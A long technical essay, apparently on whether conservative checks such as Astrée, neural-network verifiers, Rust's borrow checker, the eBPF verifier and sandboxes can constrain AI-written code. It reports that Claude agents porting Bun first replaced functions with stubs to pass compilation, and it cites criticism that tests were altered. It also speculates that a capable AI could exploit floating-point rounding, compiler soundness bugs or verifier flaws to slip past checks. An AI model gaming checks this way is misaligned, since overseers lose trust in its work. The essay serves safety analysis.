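The main program that Blanchet and colleagues analysed has 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global variables. They don't name the aircraft, but Cousot (2007) gives 130,000 lines for the first version of the Airbus A340's primary flight-control computer, so the program was probably written for that computer. It sets up its variables and then loops forever, reading its inputs, computing, writing its outputs, and waiting for the next clock tick.

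Astrée checks for run-time errors, such as reading outside an array, dividing by zero, or overflowing. It doesn't check that the aircraft flies correctly. A program that moved the elevator the wrong way would pass as long as its arithmetic and memory accesses were valid. This limited goal means nobody has to write a specification, because the conditions to check follow from the source code and the rules of C. Airbus had no formal specifications to offer, according to *ASTRÉE*, Mauborgne's lecture slides on the project.

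The initial analyser gave 1,200 false alarms on the main program. Refinements reduced these to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. The analysis took 1 hour 40 minutes on an ordinary PC of the time, or 40 minutes when the analyser used only the octagons that had proved useful in an earlier run.

Each remaining alarm marks an operation that the analyser hasn't proved safe, so someone has to examine it. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that at a 5% false-alarm rate, ruling out errors by hand in software several hundred thousand lines long would take several person-years. Eleven alarms are far more manageable, but the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas write in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that the few false alarms must be reduced to zero for safety and industrial reasons.

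To refine the analyser, Blanchet and colleagues started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They traced a sample of alarms to their causes, changed the analyser, and ran it again. One change typically removed dozens of alarms, sometimes hundreds.

Digital filters were one such cause. A filter of this kind computes each new output as aX − bY + t, where t is the new input, X is the last output, and Y is the one before it. With a = 1.5, b = 0.7, and t between −1 and 1, if X and Y both lie between −M and M, interval arithmetic allows the new output to reach 2.2M + 1. This is always larger than M, so no finite interval is stable, and the analysis concludes that X could have any value.

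The quantity Q = X² − aXY + bY² is easier to bound. When t is zero, each step multiplies Q by b, which shrinks it by 30% in this example. Blanchet and colleagues show that if 0 < b < 1 and a² < 4b, and t never exceeds T in size, then Q can't rise above (T / (1 − √b))² once it is below that level. Here the limit is about 37.5. If the filter starts at zero, X therefore stays between about −14 and 14, ignoring rounding. The points that satisfy such a limit form an ellipse, so the team added an ellipsoid domain that allows for rounding errors.

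### Why so few false alarms remained

The programs use only a small part of C. They never allocate memory while running, they don't use recursion, and they use pointers only to pass variables to functions. A tool generates much of the code from control engineers' diagrams. The same patterns, such as the filter, recur throughout the family, so a domain that handles a pattern in one program also helps with the others.

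Specialists designed the domains, and the engineers who used the tool adapted it to each program by setting a few parameters. Mauborgne notes that Airbus could neither hire highly educated experts for this work nor investigate too many false alarms. Industrial constraints also ruled out changing the flight software to make it easier to analyse, so only the analyser could be adapted.

Some alarms disappeared only because users supplied facts about the world. A counter of external events will overflow if the program runs long enough, but it rises by at most one per clock tick, so a limit on operating time also limits the counter. Users specify that limit and the ranges of some hardware inputs. These figures are part of the trusted base, along with the analyser and the compiler, so the proof no longer applies if an input falls outside its stated range.

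Astrée fits the favourable case in Pérez-Acle's admission theorem, where the programs that a check must approve have a recognisable form. Blanchet and colleagues cite a result that for any finite class of programs, some abstract domain gives full precision. Someone still has to find that domain, and for Astrée this took specialists who studied one family of programs closely. An AI agent that writes both web scrapers and billing scripts does not produce such a family. Its operators could require it to write in a restricted style, though, and an agent may tolerate restrictions that human programmers would find tedious.

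### Interval bounds for a neural network

Researchers also apply abstract interpretation to neural networks. An image classifier can be treated as a long arithmetic calculation without loops. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and in many networks a step called ReLU then replaces negative results with 0. Researchers usually ask whether the network's label for an image can change when each pixel changes by up to a small amount ε. An ε of 2/255 lets each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, move by at most 2.

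Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that can take any values from 0 to 1:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
margin = h1 - h2 + 0.75
```

The label is "cat" when the margin is positive. With intervals, x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], which ReLU leaves unchanged. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], which ReLU turns into [0, 1]. The margin therefore lies in [−0.25, 2.75]. Since this includes negative values, the check can't certify the label. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) credits this technique, called interval bound propagation, to Gowal and colleagues (2019).

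The refusal is a false alarm. h₁ is at least x₁ and h₂ is at most x₁, so the true margin is at least 0.75. As with the division example, intervals lose the relation between two quantities that depend on the same inputs.

A better method bounds each ReLU with straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Using this bound for h₂ gives a margin of at least 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.25, which is never below 0.25. This certifies the label, although the bound is still not exact.

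We can also split the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₂ is 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ + 0.75. Otherwise the margin is 2x₂ + 0.75. The exact minimum is 0.75 in both cases. However, every neuron whose sum may be positive or negative can double the number of cases.

A ReLU network has finitely many neurons, so splitting can answer any question of this kind, given exact arithmetic and unlimited time. The obstacle is therefore running time, not Rice's theorem. One set of test problems for these verifiers encodes 3-SAT logic puzzles as ReLU networks. Nobody knows a fast method for all 3-SAT puzzles, so a verifier that was fast on every network would be a major discovery.

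### What current verifiers certify

Leading verifiers combine straight-line bounds with splitting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the field's annual contest. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (about 94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. Participants proposed the problems and voted on which to include, so the 94% figure isn't a success rate for networks in general.

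The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties posed for it, though some of those properties allow only one pixel to change. It proved only 123 of 200 properties for two vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters each and use the same attention mechanism as language models. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends heavily on the type of network and the size of the input region.

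Language models are much harder to analyse. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to bound the next-word predictions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method multiplies its estimated bounds by a safety factor and then searches for violations by sampling. With a factor of 2, the search found none in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is evidence, but not proof, that the bounds hold, so the check isn't known to be sound.

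Researchers can make verification easier by training a network so that its bounds stay tight, but such networks are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It labels 83.5% of test images correctly, whereas ordinary networks commonly exceed 95%. For 66.0% of the test images, α,β-CROWN can also prove that no change of up to 2/255 alters the label. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labels about 57% of images correctly, and the proof succeeds for about 35%.

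False alarms explain only part of the gap between 83.5% and 66.0%. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the images, and some of those labels may be stable. On another 10.9% of the images, a small change does alter the label. For a wider version of the same network, the gap is 25.1 points, and timeouts account for 14.3 of them.

Recent improvements in training have been modest. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports average gains of 1.8 points in ordinary accuracy and 0.9 in certified accuracy, and describes them as in line with the best algorithmic advances in the area. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that this older method was 1.7 points better than its own on ordinary accuracy but 3.5 points worse on certifiability, so developers still have to choose between ordinary accuracy and certifiability.

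The verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the contest gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

The contest can also miss errors. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 vision transformer properties, and it received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. The benchmark's designers had already removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's score is therefore weak evidence that its proofs are correct. Ladner and colleagues list a longer-term goal for the contest of requiring proofs that others can check.

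### Proofs about real numbers

Even a verifier without bugs may prove something about the wrong object. Most of the mathematics concerns real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0 because 10^16 + 1 rounds to 10^16, but (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1.

A verifier that adds numbers in one order can derive a bound of exactly 1, while the deployed network adds them in a different order and computes 0. The network's designer can multiply this difference by a large weight so that the network gives one label on the verifier's machine and another in use.

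Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built neural networks that exploit the order and precision of operations, and misled every verifier they tested. They distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds contain the exact result, from practical soundness, where the bounds contain what the deployed machine computes. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness for the approaches then in use, including interval analysis, and argue that practical soundness takes much more computation.

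Astrée largely avoids this problem because it models the arithmetic of the target machine. The flight computers follow a standard that specifies how to round each operation. Blanchet and colleagues add that the compiler must not merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, since that could change the rounding. Such details are harder to keep constant for a neural network, which may run on several kinds of hardware with different software. Work on the problem continues, for example in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

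If nobody has tampered with a network, rounding probably matters only when the margin is very small. The attack is more worrying when the network's supplier wants to deceive the verifier, and that supplier could be a capable AI that trains or edits other networks.

### From a stable label to a harmless agent

Even if all these proofs were perfect, a certificate that small changes don't alter a label would be much weaker than a guarantee that an agent does no harm. The certificate covers only inputs close to one example. It also doesn't establish that the label is right, since a network can mislabel an image and every image near it.

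The first limitation is worse for text, which has no obvious equivalent of a small change to a pixel. One set of contest problems concerns sentence classifiers, including some that recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The designers generate rewordings of a sentence, convert them to numbers in the same way, and draw a box around the results. α,β-CROWN resolved all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662. But a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also do not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

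Whether an agent causes harm usually depends on a sequence of actions and on how the world responds to them. Verification can handle such sequences when someone can write down how the world responds. Another set of contest problems concerns controllers for simple physical systems. The designers combine the controller with equations for the system's motion and a safety certificate, which is a function that marks out a set of safe states. The verifier tries to prove that a system inside the set never leaves it. α,β-CROWN settled all twelve of these problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

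A proof of this kind shows that the controller never causes the specified harm, provided the equations are accurate. The systems in those problems have two to six state variables. For an agent that writes to people and runs programs on other machines, nobody has equations for how those people and machines will respond, or a formula that defines the harmless states.

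## Type systems: what Rust's compiler refuses and how programmers respond

Airbus would not change its flight software to suit Astrée, so specialists changed the analyser. With a type system, programmers do more of the adapting. The language has fixed rules, and its compiler, which translates source code into machine code, refuses any program that breaks them. Programmers then rewrite the code that was refused.

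### Well-typed programs

A type describes the values that an expression can produce, such as whole numbers or text. A type checker works out the type of each expression from the types of its parts, and refuses programs that contain errors such as adding a number to text. In 1978 Robin Milner proved for a small language that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong", meaning that they never reach an operation with no defined result, such as adding 1 to the word "one". A well-typed program may still give a wrong answer or run forever.

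Researchers now usually prove this property, type soundness, in two parts. They show first that a well-typed program either has finished or can take another step, and then that it is still well typed after that step. A program that starts well typed therefore never gets stuck. The proof is about the language's rules, so one proof covers every program that obeys them.

These two lines of Rust would run safely and print 2:

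```
let x: i32 = if true { 1 } else { "one" };
println!("{}", x + 1);
```

Rust's compiler refuses an `if true` expression whose branches have different types, even though the second branch never runs, because it requires both branches of an `if` to have the same type. If we replaced `true` with a search that returns false only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, a complete checker would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether to accept the program.

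Nobody needs to write programs like this, so rejecting them causes almost no inconvenience. Rust's memory rules are stricter, and they reject programs that people want to write.

### Ownership and borrowing

In older systems languages such as C and C++, programmers decide when to release each piece of memory. If they release it too early, the program may later read or overwrite memory that now holds something else, an error called use-after-free. Releasing the same memory twice, a double-free, can be just as damaging, and attackers exploit both. Many other languages avoid these errors with a garbage collector, which looks for unused memory while the program runs, but this takes time and gives programmers less control.

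Rust prevents them with rules that the compiler checks before the program runs. Every value has one owner, and the program releases the value when its owner goes out of scope. Assigning the value to a new owner makes the old name unusable, so two owners can't both release it. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, which must not outlive it. While a reference that allows changes is in use, no other reference to the same value can be used. The compiler's borrow checker enforces the borrowing rules.

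Here is a program that it rightly refuses:

```
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &v[0];
v.push(4);
println!("{}", first);
```

The second line borrows the first item of a list. The third line adds an item, and since the list has no spare room, the program would move the list to a larger area of memory and release the old one, leaving `first` pointing to released memory. The same rule prevents data races, in which one thread of a program changes memory while another is using it.

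The compiler refuses this program even if the list was created with room for ten items. In that case `push` would not move anything and the program would be safe, but the rule does not account for spare room.

Rust leaves some errors to runtime checks. For example, it doesn't require proof that every array index is in bounds. Where the compiler can't establish this, it inserts a test that stops the program before an invalid access. Rust therefore combines static checking with runtime monitoring, and a program that compiles can still halt unexpectedly.

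### A refused program and its rewrite

Huey (2026), in *Enabling the next iteration of the borrow checker on nightly*, describes a more common false rejection. The following function has the same structure as his example. It looks up a counter in a table and returns a reference to it, creating the counter first if it doesn't exist:

```
fn counter(table: &mut HashMap<u32, u32>, id: u32) -> &mut u32 {
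    if let Some(n) = table.get_mut(&id) {
        return n;
    }
    table.insert(id, 0);
    table.get_mut(&id).unwrap()
}
```

The function is safe because it reaches `insert` only when the lookup found nothing, so no reference into the table exists. But when the lookup succeeds, the function returns the reference, so the borrow must outlast the call. The stable compiler's analysis, as Huey describes it, applies this long borrow to both outcomes of the lookup. It then treats `insert` as a change to a borrowed table and refuses the function.

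Programmers can get around this by replacing the body:

```
    if !table.contains_key(&id) {
        table.insert(id, 0);
    }
    table.get_mut(&id).unwrap()
```

The test for the key returns only true or false, so no borrow remains when `insert` runs. The new version does one more lookup than the old one when the counter already exists. A programmer who knows the standard library's `entry` method can avoid the extra lookup and do the job in one short line. As with the calculator and its self-referring loop, the compiler rejects one way of writing the program and accepts another that does the same work.

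When a program is harder to rearrange, a programmer can put a value in a wrapper called `RefCell`, which tracks borrows while the program runs and stops it if two conflict. The compiler accepts more programs this way, but a mistake it would have caught shows up only when the program runs.

### Making the checker less incomplete

Rust's developers have also reduced the number of false rejections. Under the first borrow checker, a borrow stored in a variable generally lasted until the end of the enclosing block, so the checker refused the `push` example even with the last two lines swapped, when the program finishes using `first` before it changes the list. The Rust Project's *RFC 2094* proposed non-lexical lifetimes, which base the length of a borrow on the order in which instructions can run. A stated aim was to remove many of the small rewrites that programmers made only to satisfy the checker.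 The new checker replaced the old one in 2019, and the swapped version now compiles.

Accepting the `counter` function requires a more precise checker. Developers began work on one, Polonius, in 2018. The original version accepted safe programs that the existing checker refused, but it was far too slow on some code. A more limited version, Polonius Alpha, accepts functions like `counter` because it tracks which borrows are still in use on each path. In August 2026 the developers turned it on in Rust's nightly builds, which are for testing, and aimed to make it standard by the end of the year.

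Even this version rejects some safe programs, such as a loop that moves along a linked list only when a condition holds. Its extra precision also takes more computing time, as with Astrée's richer domains. It never does less work than the current checker. Huey reports relatively few significant slowdowns among the 10,000 most-downloaded Rust packages, but compiling took two to three times as long in the worst case found outside that group.

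Accepting more programs also creates new opportunities for mistakes. The Rust Project's goals for 2026 included building a formal model of Polonius Alpha and fixing a known soundness problem in it. By August, Huey knew of no remaining problems, but one purpose of the nightly trial was to find unsoundness the developers had missed, so confidence in the new checker rests partly on testing.

### Unsafe blocks

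The borrow rules can't check some necessary operations. If a Rust program calls a library written in C, for example, the compiler can't check what that library does with the memory it receives. Programmers put such operations in a block marked `unsafe`, which also allows a few others that Rust normally forbids, such as following a raw pointer (a memory address that the borrow checker doesn't track). Rust's other checks still apply inside the block. The programmer is responsible for the unchecked operations, and reviewers can find them by searching for the keyword.

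Programmers usually wrap an unsafe block in a function that other code can call without writing `unsafe`. The wrapper is sound if no safe code can use it to cause undefined behavior, which is any operation the language gives no meaning, such as reading freed memory. Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and looks for undefined behavior, can show that a wrapper is unsound. But according to the Rust Project's documentation, it can't show that a wrapper is sound, because it examines only particular runs. Someone still has to reason about every possible caller, and the `unsafe` keyword doesn't guarantee that anyone has done so.

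### Memory errors in Android

Google's Android operating system provides the best evidence that this arrangement works in practice. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++.

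The comparison is imperfect because one vulnerability is too few for a precise estimate, and much of the Rust code is new, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But the gap is so large that these problems matter little. Even if Android's Rust code had fifty times as many vulnerabilities as Google found, it would have 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the C and C++ figure.

In 2025, memory errors made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. This is weaker evidence about Rust than the comparison by lines of code, because the figure covers code in all of Android's main languages, including Java and Kotlin, and the share can also fall when other vulnerabilities become more common.

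About 4% of the Rust code is inside unsafe blocks. If those 200,000 lines were as dangerous as C, we would expect roughly 200 vulnerabilities, but Google found one. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe Rust is safer than C because some of Rust's checks remain active in it, programmers wrap it in small functions, and reviewers examine it more closely. The one vulnerability was a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a piece of memory). The compiler did not catch it, but Android's memory allocator places protected pages around large allocations, which made it impossible to exploit.

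Rust doesn't seem to have slowed Android's developers. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and developers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of engineers, but the engineers weren't assigned a language at random, so part of the difference may come from the projects they used each language for. The figures also leave out the time engineers spend satisfying the compiler before they submit a change.

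### What has been proved, and bugs in the compiler

A traditional soundness proof covers only code that follows the type rules throughout. Almost every Rust program relies on library code with unsafe blocks, so such a proof would cover very little. *RustBelt* (Jung et al., 2018) instead defines what it means for code to behave safely, whether or not it passes the type checker, and proves that all code that follows the type rules meets this definition. A library with unsafe blocks needs a separate proof, after which any safe program can use it without losing the guarantee.

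*RustBelt* presents its proof in a form that a computer can check. Jung's announcement of the paper lists the verified libraries, including several locks, the reference-counted pointers, `RefCell`, and the function that starts a new thread. The proof covers a model of a realistic subset of Rust, so it does not show that the real compiler implements the rules correctly.

Rust's compiler has had soundness bugs. Its developers have known since 2015 about one that lets safe code turn a short borrow into one that never ends. The bug was still open in 2024, when the project cve-rs used it to produce use-after-free errors without an unsafe block. A programmer is very unlikely to write the necessary code by accident, which is probably why the bug did little damage. But an AI agent trying to get a memory error past the compiler could copy that code.

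### Porting Bun with Claude agents

Agents now write Rust on a large scale under this check. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to port Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer. Bun had suffered from use-after-free errors, double-frees, and memory leaks. According to the project's plan, quoted in the Rust forum thread *TWiR quote of the week*, 75 past bugs wouldn't have compiled in a language with a borrow checker and automatic cleanup.

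Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Sumner merged the Rust version 11 days after he started, and estimates the work would have taken three engineers about a year. The model usage cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

The agents first worked out how long each stored reference should remain valid, then translated all 1,448 files without compiling anything. When they restructured the result so that it could be checked in separate parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner used these as a work queue. A script saved the errors for each part to a file and divided them among 64 copies of Claude, which worked in groups of four. In each group, one copy fixed errors, two looked for faults in the fix, and one applied the corrections.

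Here each compiler error gave an agent a small, well-defined task, though programmers often find such errors tedious. Many of the 16,000 errors concerned missing functions or conflicts between parts of the program, not memory mistakes. Sumner doesn't say how many came from the borrow checker or how many of those were false rejections.

At first, the agents got code to compile by replacing faulty functions with stubs, placeholders that don't do the function's job. A stub is memory-safe, so the compiler accepts it. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and says the problem stopped within a few hours. Evidence that the port worked came from Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. Sumner says he skipped or deleted none of them. heise's *AI Porting* reports criticism that some old tests were changed so that the Rust version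 would pass, and Sumner's statement does not rule this out.

The compiler also let some memory errors through. In one case, the Rust code passed a pipe to a C library that closes pipes a moment later. Rust's automatic cleanup would have freed the pipe's memory first, because the compiler had no information about what the library still needed. The library would then have used the freed memory (a use-after-free) and freed it again. A reviewing agent found the error before Sumner merged the port.

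When Sumner wrote his account in July, about 13,000 unsafe blocks remained, covering about 27,000 of 780,000 lines. Android has a similar share of unsafe code, but its low error rate may not apply here because the agents had translated code from a language with no borrow checker. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which is AI-generated, counted 13,365 blocks in May. It estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay unsafe.

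The audit also found functions marked safe that weren't. Random Chaos, a website summarising a public bug report, gives the example of the `PathString` type's `slice()` function. Safe code could create a `PathString` from some text, release the text, and then call `slice()`, which returned a reference to the released memory. An unsafe block had created that reference without tying its lifetime to the text's, so the borrow checker couldn't detect the error in the code that used it.

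Sumner and his colleagues released the Rust version in August as *Bun 1.4* (2026). He had earlier reported that it fixed 128 bugs and that its 19 known regressions had all been fixed. His team also added better leak detection and did further cleanup, so we can't credit the compiler with all 128 bug fixes. Measuring its contribution would require giving the same agents the same task in a language without a borrow checker.

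The port is still good evidence that agents can make a very large program pass a demanding conservative check, at least when they can use unsafe blocks to bypass parts of it. Outsiders can inspect the code and count those blocks. Sumner's estimate of the human labour saved is much harder to verify.

An operator could tell the compiler to refuse unsafe blocks in code that an agent writes. This would close the most obvious gap. On the audit's estimate, it would also have ruled out Bun, which needs thousands of unsafe blocks, mostly to work with C and C++ libraries. Memory safety is also a narrow guarantee, since a program written entirely in safe Rust can delete every file its user is allowed to delete. Some researchers have agents write well-typed Haskell, where types can also restrict what a program does to the outside world.

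Checking an agent's Rust code can be dangerous, because a Rust package may include a build script, an ordinary program that the standard tools run before they compile the rest of the package. If the agent wrote this code, that code runs before the compiler has finished checking the package. An operator who doesn't trust the agent therefore has to restrict what the script can reach on the machine.

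## Sandboxes and time limits: the Linux eBPF verifier, WebAssembly and Ethereum gas

If an agent's build script can run before anyone has checked it, the operator has to limit what the script can reach. The usual way is a sandbox, which lets a program act only through channels the operator has opened. Like a runtime monitor, a sandbox blocks forbidden acts as they happen, so it can accept almost any program. Linux uses a harder method for programs that run inside its kernel, inspecting each one before it can run.

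### Admission to the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the machine's memory and hardware. A fault in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but a fault in the kernel can crash the whole machine. eBPF lets users add small programs to a running Linux kernel, for instance to filter network traffic or measure performance. Before each program runs, the eBPF verifier must establish that it touches only memory it may use, eventually stops, and releases any locks it takes. The kernel refuses any program for which the verifier cannot establish all three.

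The verifier works on compiled code that uses eleven registers. It analyzes the code by abstract interpretation, recording a type and a range of possible values for each register. As the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page explains, the register R1 starts as a pointer to the program's input. A copy of R1 is also a pointer, but the sum of two pointers is a plain number, and the verifier rejects any program that uses that number as an address. A table lookup may return an empty result, so a program can use the result as a pointer only after checking that it isn't empty.

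This fragment reads from a network packet:

```
if (data + 14 > data_end)
    return 0;
kind = data[12];
```

Here `data` points to the start of the packet and `data_end` to the position just after its last byte. If the program gets past the test, the packet has at least 14 bytes, so the verifier allows the read. Without the test, the verifier rejects the program, even on a network where every packet is longer than 14 bytes, because nothing in the program establishes the packets' length.

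The verifier keeps five descriptions of the number in each register (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026, *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*). Four are intervals, which treat the number as signed or unsigned and as 64-bit or 32-bit. The fifth records each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. For example, the pattern 01x0 stands for 4 or 6, while the interval [4, 6] also includes 5. Each description can tighten the others, so if a register has this pattern and the interval [2, 6], the interval narrows to [4, 6]. Tests in the program also narrow the intervals, as they do in Astrée.

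Astrée uses joins to merge a program's branches, but the eBPF verifier follows each path separately, which avoids the extra values that a join can introduce. However, every branch can double the number of paths, so twenty branches in a row can produce over a million. To reduce the work, the verifier skips the rest of a path when it reaches an instruction in a state that an earlier, accepted state covers. For instance, if the code from some point onwards is safe for every value from 0 to 100, the verifier doesn't need to check it again for values from 0 to 50.

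The eBPF verifier stops after examining a million instructions and rejects the program. An instruction counts again each time the verifier examines it, so a short program with many paths can exceed the limit. The Linux kernel's *BPF Design Q&A* page lists several other limits, including one on consecutive branches, and says the only way to know whether the verifier will accept a program is to try loading it. *SafeBPF* (2024) adds that programs from users without special privileges may contain at most 4,096 instructions. These limits ensure that the verifier always finishes, but a program that exceeds them may still be safe.

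### Refusals and workarounds

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, searched the histories of three popular eBPF projects for changes that developers had made because of the verifier. They found 72, and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case. Most often, in 27 cases, developers split or simplified a program that had hit one of the verifier's limits. In 22 cases they adjusted the source so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier could follow. They restructured code in another 15 because the verifier had lost track of a value, and worked around verifier bugs in nine. We can't calculate a rate of false rejections from this, because the study didn't count the programs that passed first time or the unsafe ones that the verifier rightly refused.

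Some of these rewrites also make the program worse. BMC speeds up the Memcached data store by answering requests inside the kernel. Its design needs two eBPF programs, but its developers had to split them into seven, which made passing information between them slower, and had to restrict the size of the data that BMC handles. The accepted version therefore did less, whereas a Rust programmer can often satisfy the compiler with different code that does the same job. The verifier's limits have since risen.

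The compiler makes refusals harder to understand, because the verifier checks only the compiler's output. In Cilium, a widely used networking system, the compiler copied a pointer with an instruction for 32-bit numbers. The verifier then treated the pointer as a plain number and refused the program for using it as an address. The developers wrote that step in assembly language so that the compiler would not change it.

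*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives an even simpler case, a program that adds 1 to a field of its input. If the program is compiled without optimisation, the verifier rejects it with a message about an invalid memory access. The message identifies the instruction where verification stopped, but the program lost the necessary information earlier, and the developer has to search a log to find where. Agents that repair code by working through error messages, as Bun's did, would probably find the eBPF verifier much harder to satisfy than Rust's compiler.

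A refusal can also do damage. Vishwanathan and colleagues describe an outage in which a restart led the verifier to refuse valid networking programs in Cilium, and an entire cluster of machines lost its connectivity. They trace such refusals to paths that no run can take. Suppose the verifier's record of a register's bits shows that it holds exactly 15, while its recorded interval is still [0, 15]. On the branch where the register is at most 10, the interval shrinks to [0, 10], which contradicts the bits and proves that the branch can never run. The verifier had no way to represent a contradiction, so it could continue down the branch, reset the register to "any value", and then refuse the program because of code that would never run. They developed a test that finds such contradictions so that the verifier can drop the branch, with an average overhead of 1.48%.

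### Errors that let programs through

That error made the verifier too strict, but others have made it unsound. If the verifier calculates that a register holds at most 5 when it can hold 500, it may approve a read far outside the permitted memory. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) notes earlier bugs in this range analysis, and *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers* (2021) cites several kernel fixes for miscalculated bounds. At the 2020 Pwn2Own hacking contest, Manfred Paul used such a bug to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user account.

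Researchers have since proved parts of the verifier correct. Vishwanathan and colleagues report that proofs made with a framework called Agni show the verifier's arithmetic and branch operations to be sound, up to a test release of Linux 7.1. But the verifier also handles pointers, locks and much else, and *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes a comprehensive formal study as an open research problem. The code changes with every kernel release, so researchers have to repeat each proof.

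Jia and colleagues write that eBPF is in practice no longer meant for users without administrator rights, and that its checks guard against programming mistakes, not attacks. Vishwanathan and colleagues still describe eBPF as a way for untrusted code to program the kernel safely. If Jia and colleagues are right, one of the most widely deployed conservative checks depends on its users' good intentions. That would be a weak precedent for checking programs written by a capable agent, which could search the verifier's public source code for mistakes.

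Jia and colleagues propose replacing the verifier with their own system, Rex. Developers write kernel extensions in Rust without unsafe blocks, and a timer stops any extension that runs too long, so nobody has to prove in advance that it halts. The trusted base then includes the Rust compiler, which has soundness bugs of its own.

### WebAssembly and software fault isolation

Software fault isolation, introduced in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe et al., 1993), removes the need for most of this analysis. It gives a program its own region of memory and, before each write, adds instructions that force the address into that region.

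Suppose the region runs from address 5,000,000 to 5,999,999. The added instructions keep the last six digits of an address and set the first digit to 5. A write to 5,123,456 is unaffected, while a write to 8,123,456 goes to 5,123,456. (Real systems do this with binary digits.) A faulty program can therefore damage only its own data. Similar instructions restrict where the program can jump, so it can't skip the added ones. A static check then only has to confirm that these instructions are present, much as any program passes the no-delete rule once someone has replaced its delete instructions.

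WebAssembly, a program format that all major browsers support, builds the restriction into the language. A WebAssembly program refers to memory by position within its own block and stops if it tries to use a position beyond the end. It has no direct access to files or the network and can call only the functions that its host, such as a browser, supplies.

Confinement makes programs slower. *Adapting Software Fault Isolation to Contemporary CPU Architectures* (Sehr and colleagues, 2010) reports average overheads of under 5% on ARM processors and 7% on 64-bit Intel-type processors. *Not So Fast* (Jangda and colleagues, 2019) reports that standard benchmark programs compiled to WebAssembly ran on average 45% slower in Firefox and 55% slower in Chrome than the same programs compiled to ordinary machine code. Safety checks explain only part of that gap, because the browsers' compilers also produced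 less efficient code. Those compilers have changed since 2019.

Even a 50% slowdown may be better than weeks of rewriting, but confinement suits programs that need little from outside. An eBPF program exists to work on the kernel's data, so a private block of memory would be little use to it unless the kernel also supplied functions for reaching that data. Someone would then have to make sure that each function is safe however the program uses it.

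A confined program may also have channels that nobody intended. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that infer the contents of memory from how long a processor takes to perform certain operations. A program can use Spectre to learn what lies outside its region without issuing a forbidden read, because the rules about addresses, though correct, don't cover timing.

### Gas and machines that always halt

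A confined program can still run forever. On Ethereum, an endless loop would hold up every computer in the network, because they all run the same programs to maintain a shared ledger. Ethereum therefore charges for each instruction in units called gas, and the sender of a transaction sets a limit on how much gas it may use. If the gas runs out, the program stops and the network undoes its changes, but the sender still pays. An upgrade in December 2025 capped each transaction at 2^24 units (about 16.8 million). Since every instruction that doesn't end the program uses at least one unit, the cap also limits how many instructions a transaction can run.

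Gas stops long harmless programs along with endless ones. In 2016 the winner of a game called GovernMental couldn't collect about 1,100 ether (Ethereum's currency) because the payout first had to clear a long list of earlier participants, and that took more gas than the network then allowed.

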